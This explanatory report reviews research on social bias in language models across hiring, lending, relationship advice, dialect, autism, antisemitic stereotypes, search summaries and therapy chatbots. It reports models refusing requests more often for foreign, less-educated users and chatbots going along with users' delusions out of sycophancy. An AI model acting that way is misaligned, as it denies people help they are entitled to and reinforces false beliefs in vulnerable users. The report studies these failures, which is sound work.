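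They did this once without advice and then three more times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves so that they could control the bias:

- Neutral advice recommended one White man and one man from the other group.
- Severely biased advice recommended both men from one group and neither from the other.
- Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as often as the three embedding models from the 2024 study did.

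For some participants the biased advice matched common stereotypes, with White men recommended for high-status jobs, and for others it went against them.

The results cover 1,526 screenings by 528 people. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers counted how often White men were the majority of those picked. The figures for high-status jobs are below.

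| Advice | Screenings with a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate, favouring White men | 75% |
| Severe, favouring White men | 90% |
| Moderate, favouring other men | 25% |
| Severe, favouring other men | 9% |

Participants departed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then the departure was small. For low-status jobs, they followed severely biased advice in about 85% of choices.

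The 90% is a share of screenings, not of candidates. If p is the share of screenings with a White majority, the selection rate is (1 + p)/2 for White men and (2 − p)/2 for the other candidates. With severe bias towards White men, the rates are about 95% and 55%, a ratio of 0.58. The ratio is 0.71 with moderate bias and 0.99 without advice. Even moderately biased advice therefore moved people's selections from nearly equal rates to a ratio below the 0.8 guideline.

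A low opinion of the advice gave people little protection from its bias. When the advice severely favoured non-White men for high-status jobs, people who considered it poor still chose a White majority 45 percentage points less often than without it. Among people who said the advice was unimportant to them, severe bias that matched stereotypes changed choices by only 4 points on average, but severe bias against stereotypes changed them by 49. People may be on guard against a system that recommends only White men for management and less suspicious of the reverse. These comparisons were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

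To test a possible remedy, some participants took an Implicit Association Test about race and status before they saw the résumés, and others took it afterwards. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when the test came first. The paper supports a weaker claim, that the order of the tasks affected how far choices depended on a job's status (p = 0.006). The preference for Black candidates for high-status jobs rose by 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, and the test may have affected those choices simply by revealing what the study was about.

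### How much this says about human review

The experiment made it unusually easy to follow the AI's advice. All four qualified men were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by taking the AI's suggestion, which was often the only difference between the candidates. A real recruiter who sees a clear difference in experience might overrule a biased recommendation. The participants were paid volunteers, many with little hiring experience, and nobody got or lost a job. They were also not always careful. In 15% of the original screenings, they picked the unqualified man, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers discarded those screenings and 429 others, the latter mainly because of an error in the recommendations.

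However, close calls between similar candidates are common in hiring, and a slight preference is most likely to decide the outcome in those cases. Four minutes is also a plausible time to spend on a set of résumés. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a reviewer may carry a model's bias into close decisions, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens across a company's decisions.

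A moderate bias is also hard for a reviewer to notice. Suppose a system favours White men in 75% of such choices. A recruiter would need to count about 30 choices to distinguish this reliably from an even split, and thousands to detect a gap of two percentage points. A company that compares selection rates across all its applicants can find a bias that individual recruiters could not detect.

Human review may improve how applicants react to an organisation, even when it doesn't give them a fairer chance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants reacted better if a manager reviewed their rejection by an AI system.

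### Lawsuits and lending

Researchers rely on simulations partly because employers seldom share their records. "Getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible," Caliskan told the University of Washington. Court cases can force the disclosure of some of this information, but the best-known case has not yet established whether the software discriminated.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face the claims, which include disability discrimination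 and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026). The ruling does not decide whether Mobley is right. Since he sued in 2023, the rejections that led to the case probably came from older software, not a modern chatbot.

The case does illustrate a risk that language models share with older software. An applicant who has a 10% chance of an interview with each of 100 employers is almost certain to get at least one if they all judge her independently (1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%). If they all use the same program and it gives her the same score every time, her chance of getting any interview may stay close to 10%. A biased program could therefore shut her out of most of the companies, rather than just the one where a prejudiced manager works.

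The Amazon recruiting tool that became public in 2018 and discriminated against women also predates chatbots, as does most of the evidence on lending. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Andreas Fuster and others that found machine-learning models predicted loan defaults better than earlier methods but increased disparities between racial groups. Such models calculate risk from financial records and do not write or interpret text.

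Vohra and Ravikiran tested language models on lending directly and found the same result as in hiring. However, they used only 12 invented credit files, and names were the only sign of race or gender. A real file might include an address or a spending history, which could reveal a borrower's race even without a name.

Vohra and Ravikiran also looked at a decision closer to the award of benefits by repeating an earlier study of charitable aid with current models. The earlier study had found that models scored minority claimants slightly higher when they rated appeals one at a time, but placed some of them lower when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found differences in the same directions, but neither was statistically significant. A charity that switched from scoring appeals to ranking them might therefore change who gets help without intending to, though the evidence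 for this is weak.

### The benefits of AI in recruitment

Companies adopt these tools mainly to save time and to treat applicants more consistently, and suppliers often say that software lacks human prejudices. One customer of HireVue, which makes recruitment software, reported cutting hiring time by 90% and saving over £1 million. These figures come from HireVue itself and date from 2017, before modern language models existed.

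The best evidence on newer tools comes from a randomised trial with real jobs, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). The trial took place at a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. It randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice program built on a language model, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision.

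In the AI interviewer group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human interviewer group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The firm makes an offer to anyone who is good enough, so the extra offers need not have taken offers away from other applicants. A later version of the paper found no drop in the productivity of the people hired. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer.

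The AI interviews were more consistent and drew out more information that recruiters found useful, which probably explains part of the improvement. The gain in speed is less certain because applicants could book interviews sooner, but recruiters took about twice as long to review them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they did not want to talk to a machine.

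In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. This is encouraging, but the survey measured applicants' perceptions of the interview, not whether men and women had equal chances of an offer. People made all the decisions, so the trial tested the model as an interviewer and provides little evidence about whether it would judge applicants fairly.

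Whether a model reduces human bias depends on the people it advises or replaces. Employers have favoured White applicants in field experiments for decades. In one recent experiment with 83,000 applications to large American companies, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. A model with no racial gap would be an improvement on those employers. But the participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* were even-handed without advice, so biased recommendations could only make their choices less fair.

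AI interviews may also help companies find better candidates. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. In the first, recruiters drew up shortlists for technical jobs, some with reports of AI interviews and others with only résumés and a résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which method the recruiters had used. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the reports and 29% of the others. The difference is large, but the estimate is imprecise and only just statistically significant.

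The reports seemed to help partly by showing whether applicants had the skills they claimed. In the second experiment, about a fifth of those who completed the AI interview could not demonstrate a required skill they had listed. Such checks could help capable applicants with modest résumés, though the experiments did not track how well anyone performed after being hired.

Despite these gains, the interview burdened applicants. It takes 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of those invited completed it. Aka and colleagues cite another experiment, with roughly 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States, in which an AI-assessed interview cut the number who continued their application by about 53%. The interview deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. A company could therefore interview fewer women even if its model scored every woman who applied fairly.

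## Which groups are affected, and which are hardly studied?

A biased output can affect the people it describes, such as nurses when a model writes a story about them, or the user who requested it. It can also affect people being judged with a model's help, such as job applicants when an employer uses one to assess their CVs.

Models can treat the same group badly in one task and well in another. They often give women office jobs in fiction, and they estimate lower salaries for women than for men with the same record. But most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested offered women slightly more interviews than men, and models usually side with women when deciding who is at fault in a quarrel.

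### Blame for the same behaviour

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the person asking for advice has behaved badly. Some involve misconduct within couples, such as controlling money, reading a partner's messages and minor violence. Others involve misconduct in public or at work, such as taking credit for a colleague's work.

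Language models wrote scenarios with placeholders for the people, and other models rejected any that hinted at a gender. The researchers then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to make two versions of each scenario. In one, the user keeps bees with a partner, has moved the money for the bees' winter sugar to another part of the business, and thinks the partner should trust the plan. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered both versions of every scenario. Gemini 3 Pro then scored the answers, for example by counting condemning words and checking whether the answer put all the blame on the user.

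In the relationship scenarios, the models put all the blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4 did so 90.2% of the time for men and 67.9% for women. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Men also got 3.3 more condemning words per answer, while women got more sympathy and more explanation of their possible reasons. In the public scenarios, the gap in full blame was only about 6 points.

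The scoring seems sound. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the scorer, the gaps were in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the user's gender, and they mostly agreed with the scorer.

In the relationship scenarios, though, every man has a girlfriend and every woman has a boyfriend, so changing the user's gender also changes the gender of the person wronged. This flaw makes it unclear whether the models give harsher responses about men, more protective responses about women, or both.

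In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using every combination of genders for the narrator and the other person. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, then gave verdicts. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds that the narrator was blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one dispute, a man refused to move near his partner's university. All four models took his side when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

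Protectiveness towards women is a likelier explanation than leniency towards gay couples, even though that example also turns a gay couple into a straight one. Across the disputes, a female counterpart raised the odds of blame by about as much for female narrators as for male ones. Leniency towards gay couples should instead have reduced the blame when a female narrator had a girlfriend rather than a boyfriend. Protectiveness towards women probably also accounts for part of the large gap in GAMA-Bench's relationship scenarios.

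The effect is smaller than the odds make it seem. Most of these disputes had a fairly clear answer, and if the odds of blame are 1 to 1,000, multiplying them by nine still leaves the model almost certain to side with the narrator. Changing one person's gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts. Some of those changes went against women, and the net shift in their favour was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

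Other tests have found less bias. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) mentions a November 2026 paper in which models gave men only 0.16 points more fault on a scale from 0 to 7, and a study of ten models in which three showed no variation. The direction of the bias is fairly consistent, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

### Users who hedge

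Most people don't tell a chatbot their gender when they ask it to write an email, but their wording may hint at it. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested this with 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 wrote two versions of each request, one with features that linguists have found more often in women's English and one that avoided them. These features include hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". In the paper's example, "Compose an email" becomes "Let's compose an email together".

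The researchers tested GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all now old. Replies to the woman-associated wording were generally less formal, with shorter words and a lower reading grade. The difference was clearest in emails and job applications. When the researchers instead asked for a man's or a woman's name at the end of the letter, the name had almost no effect. A paired test that changes only names would not detect this difference.

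It is less clear that the users were worse off, since many office emails would improve with shorter words. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the researchers asked an AI to compare replies, and it usually judged those to the man-associated wording more authoritative and competent, though human colleagues might disagree. The wording may also have changed the task a little, because "let's compose an email together" invites a conversation. In the published example, the model opens with an offer to help, which the user would delete before sending the email. If the measures counted such openings, the emails would have seemed less formal than they were.

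The rewritten requests also contained many features that are uncommon in practice. In the collection that Van Koevering and Field drew on, about 5% of requests contain hedges and under 1% contain tag questions. They compared writing styles rather than women and men, so the plainer email would go to anyone who hedges instead of typing a blunt order, whatever their gender.

### Dialect and race

Language models can treat people differently because of their dialect. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King borrowed the matched guise method from linguistics, in which people hear the same message in two accents and describe the speaker. They gave language models texts in African American English and in standard English and asked about the writers, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less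 prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were also more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death.

When a prompt named African Americans directly, the same models were comparatively positive about them. Haq and Saldías write that the contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback. That training seems to have changed how the models responded to the group's name much more than how they responded to its speech.

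Later work suggests that the problem has outlasted those older models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models still judged tweets in African American English less favourably, and that the gap widened when they compared two tweets directly. Contrary to earlier research, telling the model the name of the dialect widened the gap further. Models may avoid bias more reliably when a prompt contains the word "Black" than when it names a dialect. Training a model to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same score reduced the bias.

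Speakers of African American English can also get worse service. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes models that change a user's dialect to standard English without telling them, which would ruin a song lyric or a line of dialogue. One cause may be a shortage of training examples. Haq and Saldías cite estimates that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

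Several current models treated Black and White names almost equally in hiring tests, which is encouraging, but the CVs in those tests were written in standard English. A Black applicant whose cover letter contains some dialect might not be treated equally.

### Advice to autistic users

Some autistic people tell chatbots about their autism, hoping for advice that suits them. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, a CHI conference paper, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how this disclosure changes the advice. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 documented stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted or have no interest in romance. In one dilemma, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks.

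To check that each dilemma was relevant to its stereotype, the researchers first had the user claim either the stereotyped trait or its opposite. They then compared users who said they were autistic with users who did not mention autism. Six models, all now superseded, produced 345,000 replies.

Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The biggest changes were in advice about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline them 74.4% of the time if they mentioned autism and 15.5% of the time if they didn't. The models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and new experiences. Mentioning autism made little difference for the stereotypes about honesty and low intelligence.

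Someone who finds crowded bars exhausting may be glad of cautious advice that it is fine to go home. To find out whether the difference in advice was harmful, Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice supportive, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would keep isolated people isolated. One said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics". The models also had to choose one of two options, whereas in an ordinary chat their replies could have included a question about how tired the user was.

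### Admired but not liked

A stereotype can be hostile as a whole even when every part of it sounds neutral or flattering. Gutman and Gilead (2026), in *From Myth to Model*, studied this in portrayals of Jews. According to Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, they had ChatGPT list 126 typically Jewish names, such as Noah Weiss, and 126 others, such as Tyler Johnson, and then write a 100-word biography for each. The researchers removed the names and all references to religion, and asked a model to rate the characters.

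The characters originally given Jewish names got higher ratings for competence, privilege, dominance and self-control, but lower ratings for likeability and community spirit. When asked for fictional characters with similar profiles, the models offered Sherlock Holmes, Walter White and Michael Corleone for the Jewish names, and Charlie Brown and Bilbo Baggins for the others. Hundreds of Americans who read the biographies without the names saw the same pattern, according to Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026). The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says* reports the researchers' concern that people envy and distrust a group they see as able but cold.

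A model might rate these characters as privileged because American Jews are on average better educated, but that would not explain why it makes them less likeable. However, the surnames Weiss and Horowitz differ from Johnson and Wilson in more than the religion they suggest. Testing Greek or Chinese surnames would show whether models give this profile only to Jewish characters. The main model tested, GPT-4 Turbo, is also old, but *StereoTales*, which tested 23 recent models, found a narrower version of the same stereotype in the jobs they gave Jewish characters.

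### Alone with an Algerian

In August 2026, a French comedian known as Alicia C'est Tout typed "I am alone with an Italian" into Google, in French. The AI summary above the search results told her to enjoy the Italian charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the summary gave her the police number within two sentences, in case she felt in danger. Her video went viral, and Euronews based the headline of *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) on similar contrasts.

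Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, repeated the experiment with Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities she tried over several African ones, to varying degrees, and treated *gitans*, a French word for Roma people, as dangerous. Capoccia (2026), in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports that English searches about an Indian or a Chinese man produced advice to move to a crowded public place. Google said it had fixed the problem, but some biased answers were still appearing on 28 August.

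These tests are small and informal, and a search summary can change from one day to the next. But they involve a product that millions of people use and a request that someone might really type. The bias can hurt Algerians, who are insulted by the description, and also a woman in danger from an Italian, who gets a weaker warning.

The case also shows that the affected group changes with language and country. Saliou attributes the answers about *gitans* to widespread anti-Roma racism. The harmful associations in *StereoTales* also varied greatly between languages. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* describes research by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, in which every chatbot tested was worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Some groups exist only locally. Few people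 outside South Korea would recognise the word *jibangdae*, which refers to provincial universities, let alone test a model for prejudice against their graduates.

### The evidence by group

The table lists one finding for each group. "Strength" refers to how strong the evidence is that models produce the bias, not to the bias's effects on people.

| Group | Position | Finding | Models tested | Strength |
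|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | User, judged | More blame for the same conduct (Si and colleagues) | Ten, 2025–26 | Strong |
| Women | User | Plainer replies to woman-associated wording (Van Koevering and Field) | Four older models | Moderate |
| Black Americans | Judged | Nine of 13 newer models slightly favoured Black names (Gao and colleagues) | Up to 2026 | Strong, but other tests found no gap |
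| Speakers of African American English | Judged | Worse jobs and harsher verdicts (Hofmann and colleagues) | GPT-4 and older | Strong for those models |
| Jews | Described | Competent but less likeable (Gutman and Gilead) | GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek, Mistral | Moderate |
| Algerians and Roma in France | Described | Presented as a danger (Saliou) | Google's products, ChatGPT, Claude, 2026 | Weak, few requests |
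| Autistic people | User | Advice to avoid social events (Wohn and colleagues) | Six older models | Strong for two-option questions |
| Non-binary people | Described | Placed in the arts (*StereoTales*) | 23 recent models | Strong |
| Poorer people | Described | Given little schooling (*StereoTales*) | 23 recent models | Strong |
| Latin American immigrants | Described | Poorly educated, in English (*StereoTales*) | 23 recent models | Moderate |
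| Indian castes | Described | "Pure" completed with "Brahmin" (Kumar and colleagues) | Seven, mostly small | Weak, may report a real prejudice |
| Older people | Judged | Mobley's claim that software rejected him for being over 40 | Workday's software | Unproven |

For gay, lesbian and transgender people, *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports stereotyped portrayals.

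### Two groups at once

When Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus, its refusal rate was high only for users who were both foreign and less educated. Researchers call such an effect intersectional because it concerns people who belong to two or more groups at once. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989. One of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors, in which the court noted that the company had hired women, but those women were White.

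Averages can hide an effect like this completely. Suppose a model approves these shares of equally qualified applicants, with the same number in each group (the figures are invented):

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | |

An audit can find no gap between Black and White applicants, and none between men and women, even when Black women are 20 points behind Black men. A group can also have an advantage on average while some of its members are at a disadvantage. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested in 2024 mostly favoured men's names over women's, yet Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of comparisons.

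Researchers often skip comparisons between combinations of traits because these require a lot of data. Two genders, six ethnic groups, three age bands and the presence or absence of a disability make 72 combinations. With 7,200 CVs, an auditor has 3,600 for each gender and can reliably detect a gap of about 2 or 3 percentage points between men and women. But each combination has only 100 CVs, so the auditor can reliably detect a gap between two combinations only if it is at least about 14 points.

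### Who is missing from the research

Much of the research uses the categories of the United States census, which fit other countries badly. Until 2024, American federal standards counted people of North African descent as White. An audit that followed them would have put an Algerian applicant in the same group as an Italian one, so it could not have detected a difference in how the two were treated. It would also have counted most Jews and Roma as White.

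The paired test is also limited because names suggest only some traits. A first name usually suggests a gender and a surname may suggest an ethnic group, so researchers can test for both without stating either. Van Koevering and Field, for example, took the names they used from the 1990 US census. But a name doesn't reveal whether someone is autistic, gay or poor, so researchers usually have to state those traits to test for them. The dialect studies suggest that models can treat a stated identity quite differently from an implied one. Much of what is known about autistic users therefore concerns people who disclose their autism. Wohn and colleagues found little earlier research on models' biases about autism.

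Even the research on gender mostly covers men and women. GAMA-Bench compares only these two groups, and Van Koevering and Field note that few studies measure how language varies among people outside them.

Language is probably the largest barrier, and the languages in which models work worst are also the hardest to test. *StereoTales* covers ten languages, which is unusually many, but Africa alone has well over a thousand. A researcher who wants to add Amharic needs native speakers to check the prompts and rate the results, and usually a second model to read thousands of answers. That model is likely to be weak in Amharic too, because it also learned from very little Amharic text. The same shortage affects Indigenous languages, and researchers have historically done little work on how being left out affects Indigenous people.

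### Can a model be unfair to a majority?

Men are not a numerical majority, but people who ask whether bias against a majority counts usually mean a group with more power. The GAMA-Bench result counts as bias unless someone can give a good reason for the difference.

Physical danger is the most plausible explanation, since a man's violence is on average more likely to injure his partner, but it can explain only a small part of the difference. If it were the whole explanation, the gap should be widest for violence and close to zero for money. The models did rate men's conduct as more serious by the widest margin in scenarios of minor violence (0.49 points on a five-point scale), but the margin for control of money was 0.39. The gap in full blame was smaller for violence (19 percentage points) than for money (21) or invasion of privacy (26).

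People who accept that this is bias may still think it matters less. Corvi and colleagues, for instance, count a text as a representational harm only when it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, and lecturing a man about his girlfriend's sugar money does little to entrench one. A small disadvantage also weighs more on people who already face many others. American employers still contact fewer applicants with Black names, so a hiring model that slightly favors those applicants could narrow the overall gap.

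The reply is that each hiring decision affects an individual. The White applicant whom the model turns down is not the person who benefited from another employer's prejudice, and a fairer overall result does not help him. American employment law is roughly consistent with this view. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that majority-group members who claim discrimination do not have to meet a higher standard of proof.

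The reply seems stronger for a chatbot's advice than for hiring, because leniency in one couple's quarrel does not correct an injustice in another's. Leniency towards women may not even help them. Sharma and colleagues connect it with benevolent sexism, the protective attitude that treats women as dependent and in need of care. When a woman asks a chatbot about the way she controls her boyfriend's money, a gentle answer about her insecurities also leaves him worse off.

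## Do the benefits of AI therapy outweigh the harms of bias?

Therapy chatbots seem to ease depression slightly over a few weeks, at least for people who are not in crisis. Researchers have found biased replies to people in distress, but they have not measured how much harm those replies cause. Whether the benefits outweigh the risk therefore depends largely on what help a person would get without a chatbot.

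Some people confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were not built for treatment. Others use products designed for it, such as Therabot, which Dartmouth College researchers trained on therapy dialogues. In Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Therabot's developers warn that companion chatbots can be very engaging without being trained or tested to treat clinical symptoms.

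A chatbot's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, mention a bot on the website Character.ai called "Licensed CBT Therapist", which had taken part in almost 20 million chats. (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits.)

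### Who confides in a chatbot, and why

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries in November 2025. Of these, 1,343 (29%) had used an AI chatbot for emotional support. The share ranged from 20% in France to 59% in the United Kingdom. The British figure is hard to believe as a national estimate, because 45 of the 184 British users said they had a PhD. Respondents came from an online panel, whose members probably use chatbots more than most people do.

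Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people like chatbots because they are available at any hour, cost less than therapy and do not judge. These reasons make sense given how scarce treatment is. According to Moore and colleagues, 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, get even minimally adequate treatment. Waiting times average more than three months. Kuta, Novak and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people disclosed more, and worried less about being judged, when they believed they were talking to a computer.

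The survey doesn't support the idea that chatbots mostly serve people with the least access to care. Only 14% of the users surveyed placed themselves on the bottom four rungs of a ten-rung ladder of social status, and 72% had a degree. But because the panel included so many graduates, the survey can't settle who the main users are.

### Blaming distress on identity

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, used a paired test to check whether models respond differently to people in distress because of who they are. They collected 1,154 social media posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm, and 153 about loneliness that did neither. They left out any post that mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, disability or immigration status. They then added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant", to the start of a post and left the rest unchanged.

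Each post had 16 versions. Nine had an added sentence naming a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant), and four had one naming a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two described the writer as a student or a teacher, and one had no added sentence. Six models replied to every version: Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and four small downloadable models. A seventh model, GPT-5-nano, assessed the replies.

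The safety of the replies hardly depended on the writer's identity. Each model recognised a risk of suicide and gave details of a crisis service at similar rates for marginalised and majority identities, with differences of less than two percentage points. No model refused to engage more often when the writer was marginalised. Safety varied far more between models. Gemini recognised the risk in 96% to 98% of replies, and Phi-4-mini in about half.

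The models' explanations for the distress did depend on the writer's identity. In the larger collection of posts, 4.6% of Gemini's replies to marginalised writers suggested that the writer's identity was a cause of the distress, compared with 0.5% of its replies to majority writers. In the other collection, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same rates, while the other four models did this much less often.

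In one post, a person recovering from surgery was worried about rent and a relationship. The model's reply mentioned "financial worries" when the post began "I'm White", but the corresponding sentence mentioned "your immigration status" when the post began "I'm an immigrant". The second reply is just as kind, but it leaves out a problem the writer had described and adds one the writer had not described. Goel and colleagues call this compassionate othering, a term from research on how medical students wrote about a refugee patient.

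The table gives average rates across the six models for some of the identities, in the collection of 500 posts about self-harm.

| Added sentence says the writer is | Reply blames distress on this | Reply offers a resource for this group |
|---|---|---|
| An immigrant | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Trans | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Disabled | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Black | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Muslim | 0.4% | 15.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.1% |
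| A teacher | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Immigrants fared worst by this measure. Gemini attributed their distress to being an immigrant in 34% of its replies in this collection, yet the models rarely suggested a service for immigrants. The resources they offered most often were the Trevor Project and Trans Lifeline, two American services for LGBTQ+ people. This may be because no helpline for immigrants is as well known, but immigrants in distress still face assumptions about its cause, usually without being referred to a service for them.

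The models seldom assumed that a teacher's job was the problem, but they more readily assumed that an immigrant's problem was immigration, although both can cause distress. That assumption may sometimes be right, because people usually mention something for a reason, and someone who opens with "I'm an immigrant" may well mean that it matters. Goel and colleagues accept that an explanation the post does not support may still be true, and that some writers might feel understood, but a good listener who was unsure would ask the writer instead of assuming.

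The true rates are uncertain and could be noticeably higher than the reported ones. One of the researchers checked 25 replies that GPT-5-nano had flagged for blaming identity and agreed with 24. The researcher also checked 25 unflagged replies and found no missed cases, but with a sample that small, up to about 11% of unflagged replies could still be missed cases.

This kind of bias was also more common when the writer was not suicidal. Across the six models, 5.8% of replies to the 153 posts about loneliness blamed a marginalised identity and 0.3% blamed a majority identity. The rate for immigrants was 14.3%. Most people who confide in a chatbot are probably more like these writers than the ones in crisis.

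All these results come from prompting the model with a short instruction to be helpful and empathetic. Goel and colleagues also tried longer instructions, written with a clinician, which told the model to judge the level of risk first and then follow set steps. With these instructions, between 93% and 100% of replies gave details of a crisis service. The rate of blaming a marginalised identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% in the larger collection and from 3.6% to 0.8% in the smaller one.

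This is a large improvement from a page of instructions, but it isn't evidence that the models had learned to interpret distress better. The instructions were to reply to anyone in crisis in fewer than about 150 words, with no advice, so the models had little room to explain anything. Their replies also took less account of identity in general, including when a writer might have welcomed it. The same trade-off arose with autistic users, some of whom found tailored advice supportive while others found it patronising.

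The study tested what models wrote in a single reply. Nobody in distress read the replies, so the study can't show whether the immigrant with the rent problem would have felt misunderstood, corrected the chatbot or closed the app.

### Stigma towards mental illness

Models can stereotype people with mental illness. Moore and colleagues gave five models short descriptions of invented people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only ordinary troubles. The descriptions came from a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers then asked each model questions such as whether it would be willing to work closely with the person.

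GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. Four of the five models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and none showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. Every model always answered that it would be unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

A program has no family, so it is unclear what these answers measure. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a client. Their second experiment is more informative because it tested models' replies to messages that a client might send. They wrote ten messages, two for each of five serious symptoms, and used clinical guidelines to decide which replies were appropriate.

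GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. They handled mania well, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time and often went along with the false belief. About half of the replies from commercial therapy bots were appropriate, no better than the general models, though each bot answered only ten messages.

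A chatbot that serves people with delusions less well than other clients does a quality-of-service harm, even if the cause is not an attitude towards psychosis. Moore and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user says, which does more damage when the user has lost touch with reality.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) repeated the first experiment with eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and added four more conditions. They also examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In one example, a model wrote that it would accept a woman with depression because her illness was treatable, which implies that someone with an untreatable illness would be less welcome.

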